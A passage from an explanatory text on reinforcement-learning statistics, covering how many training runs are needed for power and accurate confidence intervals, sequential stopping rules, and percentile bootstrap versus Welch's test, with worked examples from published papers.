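DDPG's interval on Hopper is 1,763 points wide with five runs. Halving an interval's width takes four times as many runs, so 20 runs would narrow it to about 880 points. Reaching a width of 400 would take 5 × (1,763/400)², or about 97 runs, and reaching 200 would take almost 390.

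The figure of 97 runs is rough because DDPG's standard deviation of 1,026 comes from only five runs. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 610 to 2,950, which would put the number of runs needed between about 36 and 840.

Comparing two algorithms takes more runs than measuring one, because both means are uncertain. If each algorithm has standard deviation s and n runs, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n), and the 95 percent interval is 3.92 times as wide as the standard error. The table shows the power at different interval widths if both algorithms varied as much as DDPG did on Hopper. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size, here 400 points.

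| Width of the interval for the difference | Power to detect 400 points | Runs per algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 50% | 51 |
| 560 | 80% | 103 |
| 400 | 98% | 202 |

Experimenters usually aim for 80 percent power. The observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is 2.8 standard errors, the observed one will clear that bar unless it falls more than 0.84 standard errors short, which happens 20 percent of the time. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a handy rule:

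runs per algorithm ≈ 16 × (s/δ)²

For a fixed total number of runs, the interval for the difference between two algorithms is narrowest when each algorithm's share of the runs is proportional to its standard deviation. On Hopper, PPO's standard deviation was only about 150. With 100 runs to divide between DDPG and PPO, an even split would give the difference a standard error of about 147, while 87 runs for DDPG and 13 for PPO would give about 118.

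### The lift test

Henderson and colleagues suggest another way to check whether an experiment has enough runs, borrowed from the A/B tests that companies use to compare versions of a website. They multiply every observed score by 1.25 to create an improved set, then run many bootstrap simulations with the two sets and count how often the improvement is statistically significant. If it rarely is, the experiment needs more runs.

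The table shows the percentage of simulations in which the improved copy tested as significantly better and, in brackets, the percentage in which it tested as significantly worse.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 (0) | 12 (9) | 21 (0) | 11 (28) |
| Hopper | 10 (29) | 11 (9) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Walker2d | 0 (11) | 10 (30) | 100 (0) | 31 (9) |
| Swimmer | 0 (10) | 40 (0) | 0 (11) | 60 (0) |

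Every simulation detected the improvement for TRPO on Hopper, but none did for DDPG on HalfCheetah. Henderson and colleagues concluded that TRPO on Hopper needed no more runs. The general pattern is believable because the three cases with 100 percent detection also have the narrowest intervals relative to the mean.

The figures in brackets are much harder to believe. A copy with every score raised by a quarter should almost never test as significantly worse than the original, yet in six of the 16 cases it tested as worse more often than better. For DDPG on Hopper, the published mean and standard error suggest that about 8 percent of simulations should favour the improved copy and fewer than 1 percent the original. The reported figures are 10 percent and 29 percent. Bootstrap tests with five runs produce too many false positives, but not nearly enough to explain the 29 percent.

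The paper doesn't explain these entries. All the percentages in its table are within two points of a multiple of ten, which might mean that only about ten random draws determined most of each result. That would make the percentages very noisy, but it wouldn't explain why the improved copy lost so often. The table is therefore a poor guide to how many runs each algorithm needed.

The test also has a weakness, because a 25 percent lift is a different number of points for each algorithm. For TRPO on Hopper it is 741 points, about three times the actual gap of 250 between TRPO and PPO. Five runs that pass the test are enough to detect a huge improvement, but may still be too few to detect the differences an experimenter is likely to meet. If scores are negative, as on Mountain Car, multiplying them by 1.25 makes them worse.

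Adding δ to every score avoids both problems. The same simulation can also try out larger numbers of runs than the experimenter has so far:

```
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import ttest_ind

rng = np.random.default_rng(seed=0)

def power(scores, delta, n, sims=10000):
    a = rng.choice(scores, size=(sims, n))
    b = rng.choice(scores, size=(sims, n)) + delta
    t, p = ttest_ind(b, a, axis=1, equal_var=False)
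    return np.mean((p < 0.05) & (t > 0))
```

The experimenter raises `n` until the result reaches 0.8. With only five observed scores, this `n` will be too low on average, because resampling five scores understates the variance by a fifth. Multiplying `n` by 1.25 corrects for that, but not for a sample whose spread happens to be unrepresentative.

### Power analysis with two versions of DDPG

Colas and colleagues calculate power with a formula instead of a simulation. Their example is the previous section's comparison of two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that explores by adding noise to the network's parameters. The five runs of each version served as a pilot study (a small first experiment) and gave standard deviations of 1,341 and 990.

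For a true difference ε and n runs each, the expected t value is

t_ε = ε / √((s₁² + s₂²)/n)

The chance of missing the difference is roughly the chance that a t-distributed variable falls below t_α − t_ε, where t_α is the value needed for significance. Colas and colleagues set ε to the observed difference of 1,382. With five runs, t_ε is 1.85 and t_α is about 1.88, so the chance of missing the difference is 51 percent. With ten runs it falls to 19 percent, just under their 20 percent limit.

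These figures are for a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The usual two-tailed test needs a larger t value, so by the same formula it would miss the difference about 68 percent of the time with five runs and 31 percent with ten. It would need 13 runs to get below 20 percent.

Using the observed difference as ε is also risky because that difference is uncertain, and it makes the calculation partly circular. The pilot's two-tailed p-value was 0.10, so its one-tailed p-value was about 0.05, right at the threshold. For a result at the threshold, using the observed difference as ε always gives a power of about 50 percent, so the 51 percent adds little information beyond the p-value. The calculation is more useful with an ε chosen in advance. A two-tailed test would need about 46 runs per version to detect a difference of 700 points with 80 percent power, and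 about 180 runs per version to detect 350 points with the same power.

Colas and colleagues then compared ten runs of each version and got means of 3,690 and 5,323. Both Welch's test and the bootstrap found a significant difference. They reported a p-value of 0.0037. The published means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.011, but the conclusion is the same.

The lower end of the pilot's bootstrap interval may be a misprint. The paper gives the five-run interval for the difference as 795 to 2,692. Based on the reported standard deviations, the resampled differences should have a standard deviation of about 667, which puts the interval near 1,382 ± 1,307, or 75 to 2,689. The upper end matches almost exactly, but the lower end is about 720 points off. An interval starting at 795 would look like strong evidence for the second version, while one starting at 75 only just excludes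 zero.

### Typical numbers of runs

In their later paper, Colas and colleagues simulated thousands of comparisons to measure power directly. They expressed the true difference as a relative effect size, the difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. The table shows how often Welch's test detected the difference when scores had a bell-shaped distribution.

| Relative effect size | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
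|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 19% | 34% | 69% | 94% |
| 1 | 27% | 55% | 86% | – | – |
| 2 | 77% | 99% | – | – | – |

Based on these results, the recommended number of runs is about 100 for an effect size of 0.5, about 20 for an effect size of 1, and 5 to 10 for an effect size of 2. The first figure is higher than necessary because no numbers between 50 and 100 were tested. The standard formula for a t-test gives 64, 17 and 6 for the same effect sizes.

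They also trained SAC and TD3 (a successor to DDPG) 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations, which they call a relatively strong effect, and they estimated that detecting it would take 10 to 15 runs per algorithm. That estimate looks too low, since the standard formula gives about 20, and in their own simulations a test with ten runs detected a slightly larger effect only 55 percent of the time.

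Five runs are therefore enough only when the difference is at least about twice the standard deviation between runs. A researcher who finds no significant difference with five runs has usually learned little, because they would miss even a difference of one standard deviation about three times out of four.

### When the pilot underestimates the spread

All these calculations need a standard deviation, and an estimate from a small pilot can easily be much too low. Colas and colleagues illustrate this in their 2018 tutorial with two algorithms whose scores have a true standard deviation of 1 and differ by 0.9 on average. Each algorithm needs 17 runs to keep the chance of missing this difference below 20 percent. If the pilot estimate is 0.6 for both standard deviations, the same calculation gives only seven runs each, and the true chance of missing the difference is then about 54 percent.

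If scores are normally distributed, an error that large will occur in about 6 percent of pilots. Five runs of one algorithm will give a standard deviation of 0.6 or less about 16 percent of the time, but the calculation averages the variances of both algorithms, and that average is less often as low as 0.36 (the square of 0.6).

Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives. But a 20-run pilot may take more compute than the experiment it is meant to plan. An alternative that uses less compute is to keep the pilot small and multiply the formula's result by a safety factor. If scores are normally distributed, the factors below give an 80 percent chance that the planned number of runs is enough to reach the target interval width for one algorithm.

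| Runs in the pilot | Multiply the planned number of runs by |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.4 |

DDPG on Hopper has a standard deviation of 1,026, so an interval 400 wide requires 101 runs, or about 245 with the safety factor. That may be more than anyone wants to train, but it is better to know this before starting than to find the interval still too wide after 97 runs.

### How widths shrank in CRAX

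Tomilin and colleagues used their fast simulator to measure how much adding seeds helps. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of eight tasks, then computed 95 percent intervals from different numbers of seeds. Averaged over the tasks, the interval shrank from about 90 percent of the mean with two seeds to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. They describe the gains beyond five seeds as small.

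These percentages are half-widths, the distance from the mean to one end of the interval, so the full relative widths are about 180, 80 and 44 percent. Each figure is an average over all eight algorithms and over both reward and cost (a measure of how often the agent breaks a safety rule).

The early drop is steeper than the square-root rule predicts, since going from two runs to five should only reduce 90 percent to 57 percent. Student's t would explain much of the difference, because its multiplier falls from 12.7 with two runs to 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five. Much of the early gain would then come from a better estimate of the spread rather than a more precise mean. That benefit shrinks quickly, but the square-root rule still applies. Going from five runs to ten narrows a typical t interval by about 40 percent, which is a useful gain when trying to distinguish two similar algorithms.

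Individual tasks can also differ widely from the average. With 10 seeds, the half-width was about 5 percent on Point Goal and Point Circle, two navigation tasks, but about 30 percent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30 percent with 20 seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. Using the same number of seeds for every task in a benchmark therefore wastes runs on some tasks and leaves the results on others inconclusive.

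On Walker Pathway, for example, the algorithm P3O had the highest average reward of any that met the safety limit, 9,137, and the paper counts this as a win. PPOLag averaged 8,974, less than 2 percent lower. If both averages had the task's typical half-width of 30 percent, the margin of error for their difference would be about 42 percent. Shrinking that to 2 percent would take more than 4,000 runs of each algorithm, and so small a difference would matter to hardly anyone. It makes more sense to call the two algorithms tied at this level of precision.

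Small samples also sometimes produced misleadingly narrow intervals. On Point Push and on Reacher Reach, a robot-arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results. Someone who added seeds only when the interval looked wide would have stopped at three.

### Going from three seeds to nine

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) added runs to check that their results weren't due to chance. Their method, PBRR, corrects a badly designed reward function by asking which of two examples of behaviour is better. They first compared it with other methods using three seeds. They then ran six more seeds for each of five methods in all four environments, although limited computing power meant fewer rounds of feedback in three of the environments.

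The evaluation of PBRR summarised the nine seeds by the interquartile mean, here the average of the middle five scores, and computed percentile intervals from 50,000 resamples. PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of feedback in three of the four environments. In the fourth, a traffic simulation, it wasn't significantly better than all of them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were right to give every method the same six extra seeds. Adding seeds only where PBRR's lead wasn't yet significant would have favoured their own method. Requiring a significant lead in at least one round is a weak standard, however, because each round is another chance for a significant result. The more convincing evidence is that PBRR scored at least as high as every alternative in every round from the second onward.

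The nine seeds also include the three that produced the original finding. If those three were lucky, they would still skew the combined result, because they make up a third of the data. Analysing only the six new seeds would avoid this problem but give a less precise estimate.

### Why stopping at significance is misleading

Adding runs only when a difference isn't significant raises the false positive rate. Suppose an experimenter trains five agents per algorithm and tests the difference, then tests again after ten and 15 runs if it still isn't significant. Even if the two algorithms are identical, each test could give a significant result by chance. The first time one does, the experimenter stops and reports a difference, without adding runs to check it.

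Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how much repeated testing raises the false positive rate for normally distributed data with known variance. Each test uses all the data so far and a 5 percent threshold.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
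| 20 | 25% |

Testing for a difference after every five runs per algorithm, up to 25, means making five tests, which nearly triples the false positive rate. With no limit on the number of runs, a significant difference would eventually appear even between identical algorithms. Repeatedly checking whether the interval for the difference excludes zero has the same problem.

Stopping early also tends to exaggerate real differences, because the experimenter is most likely to stop when the observed difference is unusually large.

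The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance. An experimenter who uses a pilot only to estimate the spread can set those runs aside and start the main experiment with new ones. An experimenter who wants to test the results twice can use a stricter threshold each time. The Bonferroni correction sets it at 2.5 percent per test, which keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5 percent as long as each test is accurate.

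### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

It is much safer to stop when the interval reaches a target width, because the width doesn't depend on which algorithm is ahead. Chow and Robbins (1965), in *On the Asymptotic Theory of Fixed-Width Sequential Confidence Intervals for the Mean*, worked out the theory. The experimenter chooses a half-width d, recalculates the variance after each new run, and stops as soon as

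n ≥ 1.96² × (v + 1/n) / d²

Here v is the variance of the scores so far, with n as the divisor. The interval is then the mean plus or minus d. The extra 1/n keeps the procedure from ending immediately if the first few scores are identical, but has almost no effect when scores are in the thousands.

Chow and Robbins proved that, for any distribution with a finite variance, coverage approaches 95 percent as the half-width d gets smaller, and the average number of runs approaches the number needed if the true variance were known. For DDPG on Hopper, a total width of 400 means d = 200. Training will stop after about 100 runs if the true standard deviation is near 1,026 and after about 35 if it is 600, so there is no need to guess it beforehand.

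The guarantee applies to small d, and so to large numbers of runs. With few runs, the procedure tends to stop when the observed spread happens to be too low. Rare failures make this worse. If one run in ten fails, there is a 59 percent chance that the first five runs include no failures. Requiring at least 20 runs before stopping reduces the chance of seeing no failures to 12 percent.

Stein (1945) proposed a more cautious method that estimates the spread only once, from the pilot. It sets the total number of runs at (t × s/d)², where s is the pilot's standard deviation and t is the multiplier for the size of the pilot. For normally distributed scores, the method has at least 95 percent coverage whatever the true spread is. That figure is an average over all possible pilots, and coverage is lower when a pilot underestimates the spread. If five runs put the standard deviation at 0.6 of its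 true value, for example, coverage is only about 90 percent. The method also requires more runs than the simple formula. For DDPG on Hopper, a five-run pilot would call for 203 runs, about twice as many, because the multiplier is 2.776 instead of 1.96.

### Stopping when the comparison is settled

Some experimenters don't need a precise estimate and only want to know which algorithm is better. For them, a test designed for repeated looks can save many runs. Mathieu and colleagues (2023) developed one for deep reinforcement learning in *AdaStop*. The experimenter fixes the batch size, the maximum number of batches and the overall error rate in advance, and then follows these steps:

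1. Train one batch of runs for each algorithm.
2. Compare the algorithms' scores, using all the batches so far.
3. Shuffle the algorithm labels many times to see how large the differences would be if the labels made no difference.
4. Declare two algorithms different if their actual difference is too large to be explained this way.
5. Train another batch for any algorithm that still has an undecided comparison, and repeat until every comparison is settled or the batches run out.

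The thresholds in step 4 divide the permitted error rate among all the looks and all the pairs of algorithms, which controls the chance of any false positive without a separate correction for multiple comparisons. Comparisons with clear differences can stop after one or two batches, leaving more computing time for the close ones.

The batch size matters because a shuffling test needs enough possible arrangements to produce a small p-value. With three runs each, there are only 20 ways to divide six scores between two algorithms, so the smallest possible two-tailed p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and the first look cannot find a difference at the 5 percent level. With five runs each, there are 252 ways and the smallest p-value is about 0.008. If an experimenter compares only two algorithms and spreads a 5 percent error rate evenly over five looks, the threshold at each look is 0.01. The first look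 can then find a difference, but only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other.

Colas and colleagues warn against using permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, because the tests had high false positive rates in their simulations. Those simulations seem to contain an error. With two runs per algorithm, a correct two-tailed test can never give a p-value below one third, but their tests gave a significant result about 30 percent of the time. When two algorithms have identical score distributions, a correct permutation test keeps to its stated error rate even with very few runs. If the distributions have the same mean but different spreads, it keeps to that rate only approximately.

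If AdaStop reaches its last batch without a decision, the algorithms may still differ by an amount that matters, which the experimenter can check by comparing the interval for the difference with δ. When a comparison ends early, the observed difference tends to be too large, so an experimenter who also needs to know the size of the gain should keep adding runs until the interval reaches a target width.

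## How far an interval from few runs can be trusted

With few runs, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. Even if scores are normally distributed, a "95 percent" percentile interval from five runs contains the true mean only about 85 percent of the time. If an algorithm occasionally fails, the interval can contain the true mean far less often.

### Why small samples give narrow intervals

A percentile interval always lies within the range of the observed scores, so it must miss the true mean if all the runs score above that mean or all score below it.

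When scores have a symmetric distribution, each run has an even chance of landing above the true mean. With three runs, the chance that all of them land above it is 1/8, and the chance that all of them land below it is also 1/8. Coverage therefore can't exceed 75 percent. For n runs the ceiling is

1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

which is 93.75 percent for five runs and 99.8 percent for ten. A percentile interval from three runs is simply their range, so for symmetric scores its coverage is exactly 75 percent, whatever the distribution's shape.

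By ten runs this ceiling hardly matters, but the interval is still too narrow. As the comparison with Student's t showed, the percentile method uses a slightly small standard error and has no counterpart to the larger t multiplier. For normal scores it gives roughly

mean ± 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n) × s/√n

The error of the mean, divided by s/√n, follows a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Coverage is therefore the chance that a t-distributed variable lies within 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n) of zero. For five runs, that limit is 1.75 and coverage is 85 percent. Coverage would be 88 percent with the correct standard error and the same multiplier of 1.96, so the multiplier causes most of the shortfall from 95 percent.

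| Runs | Highest possible coverage, symmetric scores | Approximate coverage, normal scores | Extra width of Student's t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 169% |
| 5 | 93.75% | 85% | 58% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 90% | 22% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 93% | 10% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 94% | 4% |

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that the percentile interval "badly under-covers in small samples". One example uses ten measurements of advertising time on basic cable channels, with a mean of 9.21 minutes per half-hour. The percentile interval is 8.38 to 9.99 minutes, while the Student's t interval is about 8.21 to 10.20 minutes, or 24 percent wider.

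The common formula of 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean has nearly the same flaw, so it is a poor check on the bootstrap. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, trained agents to steer tiny robots through simulated blood vessels, with ten runs per setting. They reported intervals from the 1.96 formula, found that percentile intervals agreed closely, and concluded that their main results were robust to the choice of method. But the two intervals should agree closely with ten runs, because the percentile interval is only about 5 percent narrower. For normally distributed scores, coverage is about 92 percent with the 1.96 formula and 90 percent with the percentile interval. Student's t would have been a more informative comparison, since its interval is 15 percent wider than the one they reported.

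These coverage figures are averages over narrow and wide intervals, and the narrow ones are less reliable. Suppose many experimenters each train five agents and the scores are normally distributed. An interval at the 25th percentile of width has about a 78 percent chance of containing the true mean, while one at the 75th percentile has about a 96 percent chance. The sample mean is equally accurate in both cases, but the narrower interval comes from scores that happened to be close together.

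### Failures that the sample doesn't contain

Rare failures make this problem much worse. If a share p of runs score above the true mean, the chance that all n runs land on the same side of it is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

When scores are symmetric, p is one half, and this chance shrinks quickly as runs are added. But if an occasional run scores very badly, the true mean can fall below almost all the other scores, which puts p close to 1.

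Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a toy navigation task in which the agent loses reward for stepping in puddles. About 5 percent of runs scored very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In their example, all ten runs did well, so the estimated mean was too high and the estimated spread was too low. Four of the intervals they computed from these ten runs missed the true mean, which they estimated from 250 runs.

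A narrow interval can miss the true mean when a wider one would contain it. Suppose, in a simplified case, that successful runs score close to 100 and the 5 percent that fail score 0, so the true mean is about 95. About 60 percent of ten-run experiments have no failures, and they give a very narrow interval near 100, which misses the true mean. About 32 percent have one failure, and they give a percentile interval from about 70 to 100, which contains it.

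The table shows how often an experimenter would see no failures in n runs if 5 percent of runs failed. The last column gives the highest failure rate at which n runs would include no failures at least 5 percent of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs | Chance of no failures if 5 percent of runs fail | Highest plausible failure rate after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
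| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 30 | 21% | 10% |
| 50 | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

In this example, Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean. Those numbers look too low as general advice. At the same failure rate, more than a third of 20-run experiments would include no failures, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

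Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic DQN failures in nearly every environment they tested, not just PuddleWorld. On Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space and lost reward until the episode ended. On Cliff World, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately, and others got stuck in a corner in every episode.

### Tests against known answers

To measure coverage directly, researchers need to know the true mean. They approximate it by training an algorithm many more times than usual, then draw small samples from those runs and count how often the resulting intervals miss that mean. Four such experiments have led to different recommendations.

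In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues trained DDPG 42 times on HalfCheetah. They randomly drew two equal-sized groups of 2 to 21 runs each and compared them, repeating the draw many times for each group size. All the runs came from the same algorithm, so every significant difference was a false positive.

With five runs per group, the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero about 10 percent of the time, twice the intended rate. The false positive rate of Welch's test was also above 5 percent, but by less. This is the setting in which one group of DDPG runs had appeared to outperform another. The bootstrap's rate is close to the roughly 12 percent expected for normal scores. Colas and colleagues suggest that Welch's test slightly exceeded 5 percent because their scores weren't normal and seemed to have two peaks. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 10 runs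 in the body of their tutorial, but raise the minimum to 20 in the conclusion.

In a 2019 paper, Colas and colleagues used the 192 SAC runs and 192 TD3 runs described earlier, along with three simulated distributions: a bell curve, one with two equal peaks, and a log-normal, which has a long upper tail. They shifted each pair of distributions so that the true difference was zero, drew samples of various sizes, and counted false positives for six tests.

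The bootstrap produced far too many false positives with 40 or fewer runs per algorithm, and the paper advises never using it with fewer than 50. Its intervals were too narrow, so it reported more differences than Welch's test did, both real and false. With five runs and a true difference of one standard deviation, the bootstrap found a significant difference 46 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for Welch's test. With 30 runs, both methods detected the difference about 97 percent of the time.

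When one distribution was skewed (log-normal), the false positive rate of Welch's test could reach about 10 percent, and larger samples within the tested range didn't fix this. Tests that use only the ranking of the scores, such as the Mann–Whitney test, did worse when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric. Their false positive rate rose as runs were added, because one algorithm can beat another more than half the time even when their medians are equal, and a larger sample makes the test better at detecting that imbalance.

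Agarwal and colleagues tested intervals directly instead of counting false positives. They trained DER 200 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k and treated the results from all 200 runs as the true value. For each sample size, they drew 10,000 sets of runs, computed a 95 percent interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

Percentile intervals for the median and interquartile mean across all 26 games were accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For the mean score on a single game, Agarwal and colleagues put the minimum at 20 to 30 runs, but they report that coverage was still below 95 percent for many games with 30. Scores on most games were lopsided, had long tails or had more than one peak.

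This test overstates coverage because each small sample comes from the same 200 runs that define the true value. A sample of 30 is 15 percent of the collection, so its mean tends to be closer to the collection's mean than to the mean of an unlimited number of runs. For normal scores, the true coverage of a percentile interval from 30 runs is about 93.6 percent, but this test would give about 95.5 percent. The effect is small with ten runs and large with 100. Agarwal and colleagues likewise attribute coverage above 95 percent in their largest samples to error in their estimate of the true value.

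Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, avoided this problem by running eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 environments. This was possible because the environments were small, such as Mountain Car and simple grid worlds. For each sample size from 10 to 1,000 runs, they drew 1,000 sets of results and computed percentile intervals for each algorithm's overall score across the environments. A set counted as a failure if any of the eight intervals missed the algorithm's true score.

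One of their methods for combining the environments gave each equal weight. Others used "adversarial" weights, chosen so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weighting suited it. For equal weights, the paper's text gives a minimum of 100 runs per algorithm and environment, but a plot caption gives 50. The caption gives 100 for a method that applies adversarial weights only to the environments. With adversarial weights for both the environments and the baselines used to rescale scores, ten runs were enough, but only because the intervals were too wide to distinguish the algorithms. The two minimums for equal weights may differ because the failure rate was near the 5 percent target, where an estimate from 1,000 sets has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

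These intervals already had a much higher nominal confidence level than usual, about 99.96 percent each. To correct for multiple comparisons, Jordan and colleagues had divided the 5 percent error rate by 112, the number of pairs of algorithm and environment. If the intervals had been accurate, the chance that any of the eight missed the true value would have been at most 0.4 percent. With too few runs, the actual failure rate was above 5 percent, more than ten times as high. Part of the error may come from the number of resamples, because only about two of the 10,000 lie beyond each end of an interval at this level.

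Jordan and colleagues also estimate that identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of runs. That estimate depends on their strict criterion that two algorithms are distinguishable only if their intervals don't overlap. Using intervals for the differences between algorithms would have required fewer runs.

### Why the recommended minimums differ

The four experiments recommend minimums from 10 to 100 runs, but they measured different things.

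| Experiment | What counted as an error | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Colas and colleagues, 2018 | a false difference between two groups on one task | 10 or 20 |
| Colas and colleagues, 2019 | a false difference between two algorithms | 50 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | a wrong interval for the mean on one game | 20 to 30, or more |
| Agarwal and colleagues | a wrong interval for the median or interquartile mean over 26 games | 10 |
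| Jordan and colleagues | any wrong interval among eight algorithms | 50 to 100 |

Some of the disagreement is about how much error to accept. If two algorithms have normally distributed scores with equal spreads, the bootstrap interval for their difference should give about 12 percent false positives with five runs each, 8 percent with ten, 6.4 percent with 20 and 5.5 percent with 50. The error falls gradually, so there is no sharp point at which the method starts to work. In this case, going from 20 runs to 50 removes only about one percentage point of error.

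Combining many tasks helps because the spread is estimated from many more scores. The standard deviation has nine degrees of freedom with ten runs on one task, but 234 with ten runs on each of 26 games, if the games have similar spreads. Leaving out the t multiplier then hardly matters. The standard error is still too small, because resampling within each game understates that game's variance. Allowing for both effects, if scores were normal, the interval for the overall mean would contain the true value about 88 percent of the time with three runs per game, 92 percent with five and 94 percent with ten. These figures agree well with what Agarwal and colleagues found.

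Several intervals are much less likely to all be right than any one of them is, for the same reason that making many comparisons produces more false positives. Jordan and colleagues correct for this by using much higher confidence levels, but intervals at those levels depend on the extreme percentiles of the resampled scores, which small samples estimate badly.

The number of runs needed also depends on the choice of average. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, so it ignores most rare failures. On PuddleWorld, ten runs could be enough for an accurate interval for the interquartile mean, because the true value also leaves out the 5 percent of runs that fail and is therefore easier to estimate. Patterson and colleagues warn against switching to this average just to save runs, since on a single task it can hide the failures an experimenter needs to know about.

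When comparing mean scores on one task, 20 runs per algorithm is a reasonable minimum for the percentile bootstrap if the scores look fairly symmetric, and 50 is safer if they are lopsided. With fewer runs, another method is usually better. The low minimum for combined games doesn't apply to a single task.

### Alternatives to the percentile interval

Student's t and Welch's test are the simplest alternatives. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent Student's t interval has exactly 95 percent coverage with any number of runs, even two. Welch's test comes close to its stated error rate when the two algorithms have different spreads. Both are less reliable when scores are skewed. Hesterberg argues that the traditional minimum of 30 observations is far too low for skewed data and suggests 5,000 instead. This helps explain why larger samples didn't eliminate the errors in the 2019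 simulations.

Colas and colleagues advise a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, which leaves room for such errors. With five runs per algorithm and equal spreads, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the t multiplier from 2.31 to 3.36 and widens the matching interval by 45 percent.

Another option is to adjust the t interval for skewness. Hesterberg gives the formula

mean + (κ(1 + 2t²) ± t) × s/√n

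where κ is the skewness divided by 6√n. The adjustment leaves the width unchanged but moves the interval towards the long tail. For the five scores used earlier (1,200, 2,900, 3,100, 3,300 and 3,500), κ is about -0.096. The ordinary t interval, 1,655 to 3,945, becomes about 1,010 to 3,300. Nearly all of that shift comes from one failed run, so the adjusted interval depends heavily on whether the sample happened to include it.

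The studentized bootstrap also adapts to skewness. Diez, who works on the OpenIntro statistics textbooks, considers the percentile method too unreliable to teach as the standard bootstrap. He cites Hesterberg's finding that the studentized interval is much more robust for small, skewed samples, even compared with classical methods. But the studentized interval was too wide to be useful in the earlier five-run example, so it is more practical with 20 or more runs.

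An experimenter can also keep the percentile method but raise its nominal level. Hesterberg's "expanded percentile" interval chooses the level that would give the same width as Student's t if the resampled means followed a bell curve. The share to leave out at each end is

Φ(−√(n/(n − 1)) × t)

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. To get 95 percent coverage, this formula calls for a nominal level of about 99.8 percent with five runs, 98.3 percent with ten and 96.8 percent with 20.

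For the five scores, the interval widens from 1,960–3,340 to 1,540–3,460. It still can't extend past the observed scores, so for symmetric distributions its coverage is still at most 93.75 percent. With three runs on one task, raising the level doesn't widen the interval, because the ordinary interval already spans all the observed scores. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a higher level for three runs when combining many games, which can work because results from 26 games give far more possible resamples. If the games had equal spreads and normal scores, the right level for an overall mean would be about 98.6 percent.

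None of these methods can detect failures that are missing from the sample. If ten PuddleWorld runs all succeed, their standard deviation is small, their skewness is uninformative and every resample consists of successes. Bernstein bounds handle this better because they use the range of possible scores as well as the observed spread. For scores between 0 and 1 with an observed variance v, one standard version of the 95 percent interval extends either side of the mean by

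√(2v × ln(80)/n) + 7 × ln(80)/(3(n − 1))

The second term allows for rare extreme scores, and it remains even if all the observed scores are identical. It is 1.14 with ten runs, 0.35 with 30 and 0.01 with 1,000. The value for ten runs is larger than the entire range of possible scores. The guarantee holds for any distribution within those limits, but with few runs the interval may rule out almost nothing.

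On PuddleWorld, the Bernstein interval from ten runs contained the estimated true mean, but it covered most of the possible values. To detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, Patterson and colleagues needed as many as 1,000 runs with the Bernstein bound and only 30 with the percentile bootstrap. The bound is worth considering when runs take very little compute or a wrong claim would have serious consequences, but it is impractical for most deep reinforcement learning experiments.

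### Bootstrap or Welch's test

These results bear on the choice between the bootstrap, which Patterson and colleagues use by default, and Welch's test, which Colas and colleagues prefer. The case for the bootstrap is weakest when there are few runs. Patterson and colleagues describe its drawback as needing more data to produce a tight interval. With few runs, however, the percentile bootstrap produces tighter intervals than Student's t, and they miss the true mean more often. It also assumes that the observed scores represent the whole distribution, which is hard to defend with five runs.

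Hesterberg (2015) concludes that percentile intervals are less accurate than t intervals for small samples but more accurate for larger ones. This supports using Welch's t-test for the five or ten runs that most papers report. With 50 runs per algorithm, percentile and t intervals are nearly the same for symmetric scores, and the bootstrap has an advantage when the scores are skewed.

If the methods disagree when there are few runs, as they did in the five-run comparison of two versions of DDPG, the narrower bootstrap interval shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

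## Reporting when more runs cannot be afforded

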